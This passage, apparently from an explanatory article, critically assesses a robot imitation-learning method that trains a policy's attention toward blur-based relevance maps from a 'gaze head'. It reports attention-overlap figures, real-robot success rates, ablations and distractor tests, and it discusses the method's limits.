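where L is the error in predicting the demonstrator's movements. A small added network, the gaze head, learns to predict the relevant regions from the unaltered image. The researchers then freeze the gaze head and continue training the policy, with a penalty on the squared difference between its attention and the gaze head's map.

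Zhu and colleagues decided against copying the policy's existing attention because a policy can have a low error and still rely on misleading cues, but their own targets have the same problem. If a policy bases its actions on a brake light, blurring the light raises its error, and the gaze head learns to mark the light. This explains the policy well, but training the policy on it would teach it to keep relying on a misleading cue. They acknowledge that the initial policy's biases can persist, and that unfamiliar blurred images may distort the measurements.

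The score also measures how much blurring a region changes the prediction error, so it can miss a change in the predicted action. If the demonstrator moved 5 centimetres and blurring a region changes the prediction from 4 centimetres to 6, the error is still 1 centimetre and the region's relevance is zero.

To evaluate the maps, the researchers drew boxes around the parts of the picture that mattered at each stage of four tasks that require precision, such as pushing a hose into an opening. The boxes contained 16.3% of the original policy's attention, compared with 40.3% of the gaze head's map. Both maps describe the same frozen policy, so its predictions seem to have depended on the relevant regions much more than its attention suggested. However, the scaling of the blur results may account for part of the gap.

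After the final stage, 35.7% of the policy's attention was inside the boxes, and its success rate on the real robot rose from 77.0% to 91.5% over 200 trials. When the researchers trained the gaze head without the blur results, its map became almost uniform, and success on two of the tasks was 37.5%, compared with 92.5% for the full method. The targets clearly matter for performance, but there is less evidence that they protect the policy from distractions. With extra bricks scattered around a Lego assembly task, ActGaze's successes fell from 19 to 15 out of 20, and the original policy's fell from 18 to 13. Under strong lighting, both succeeded 11 times.

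Training pushed the refined policy's attention towards a target, so its overlap with the boxes does not test faithfulness either. In the Lego task, the researchers repeated the whole procedure for up to four rounds, so they also blurred images for the refined policy, but they scored the resulting maps only against the boxes. Comparing the refined policy's attention directly with its new blur results would show whether the two had come to match.
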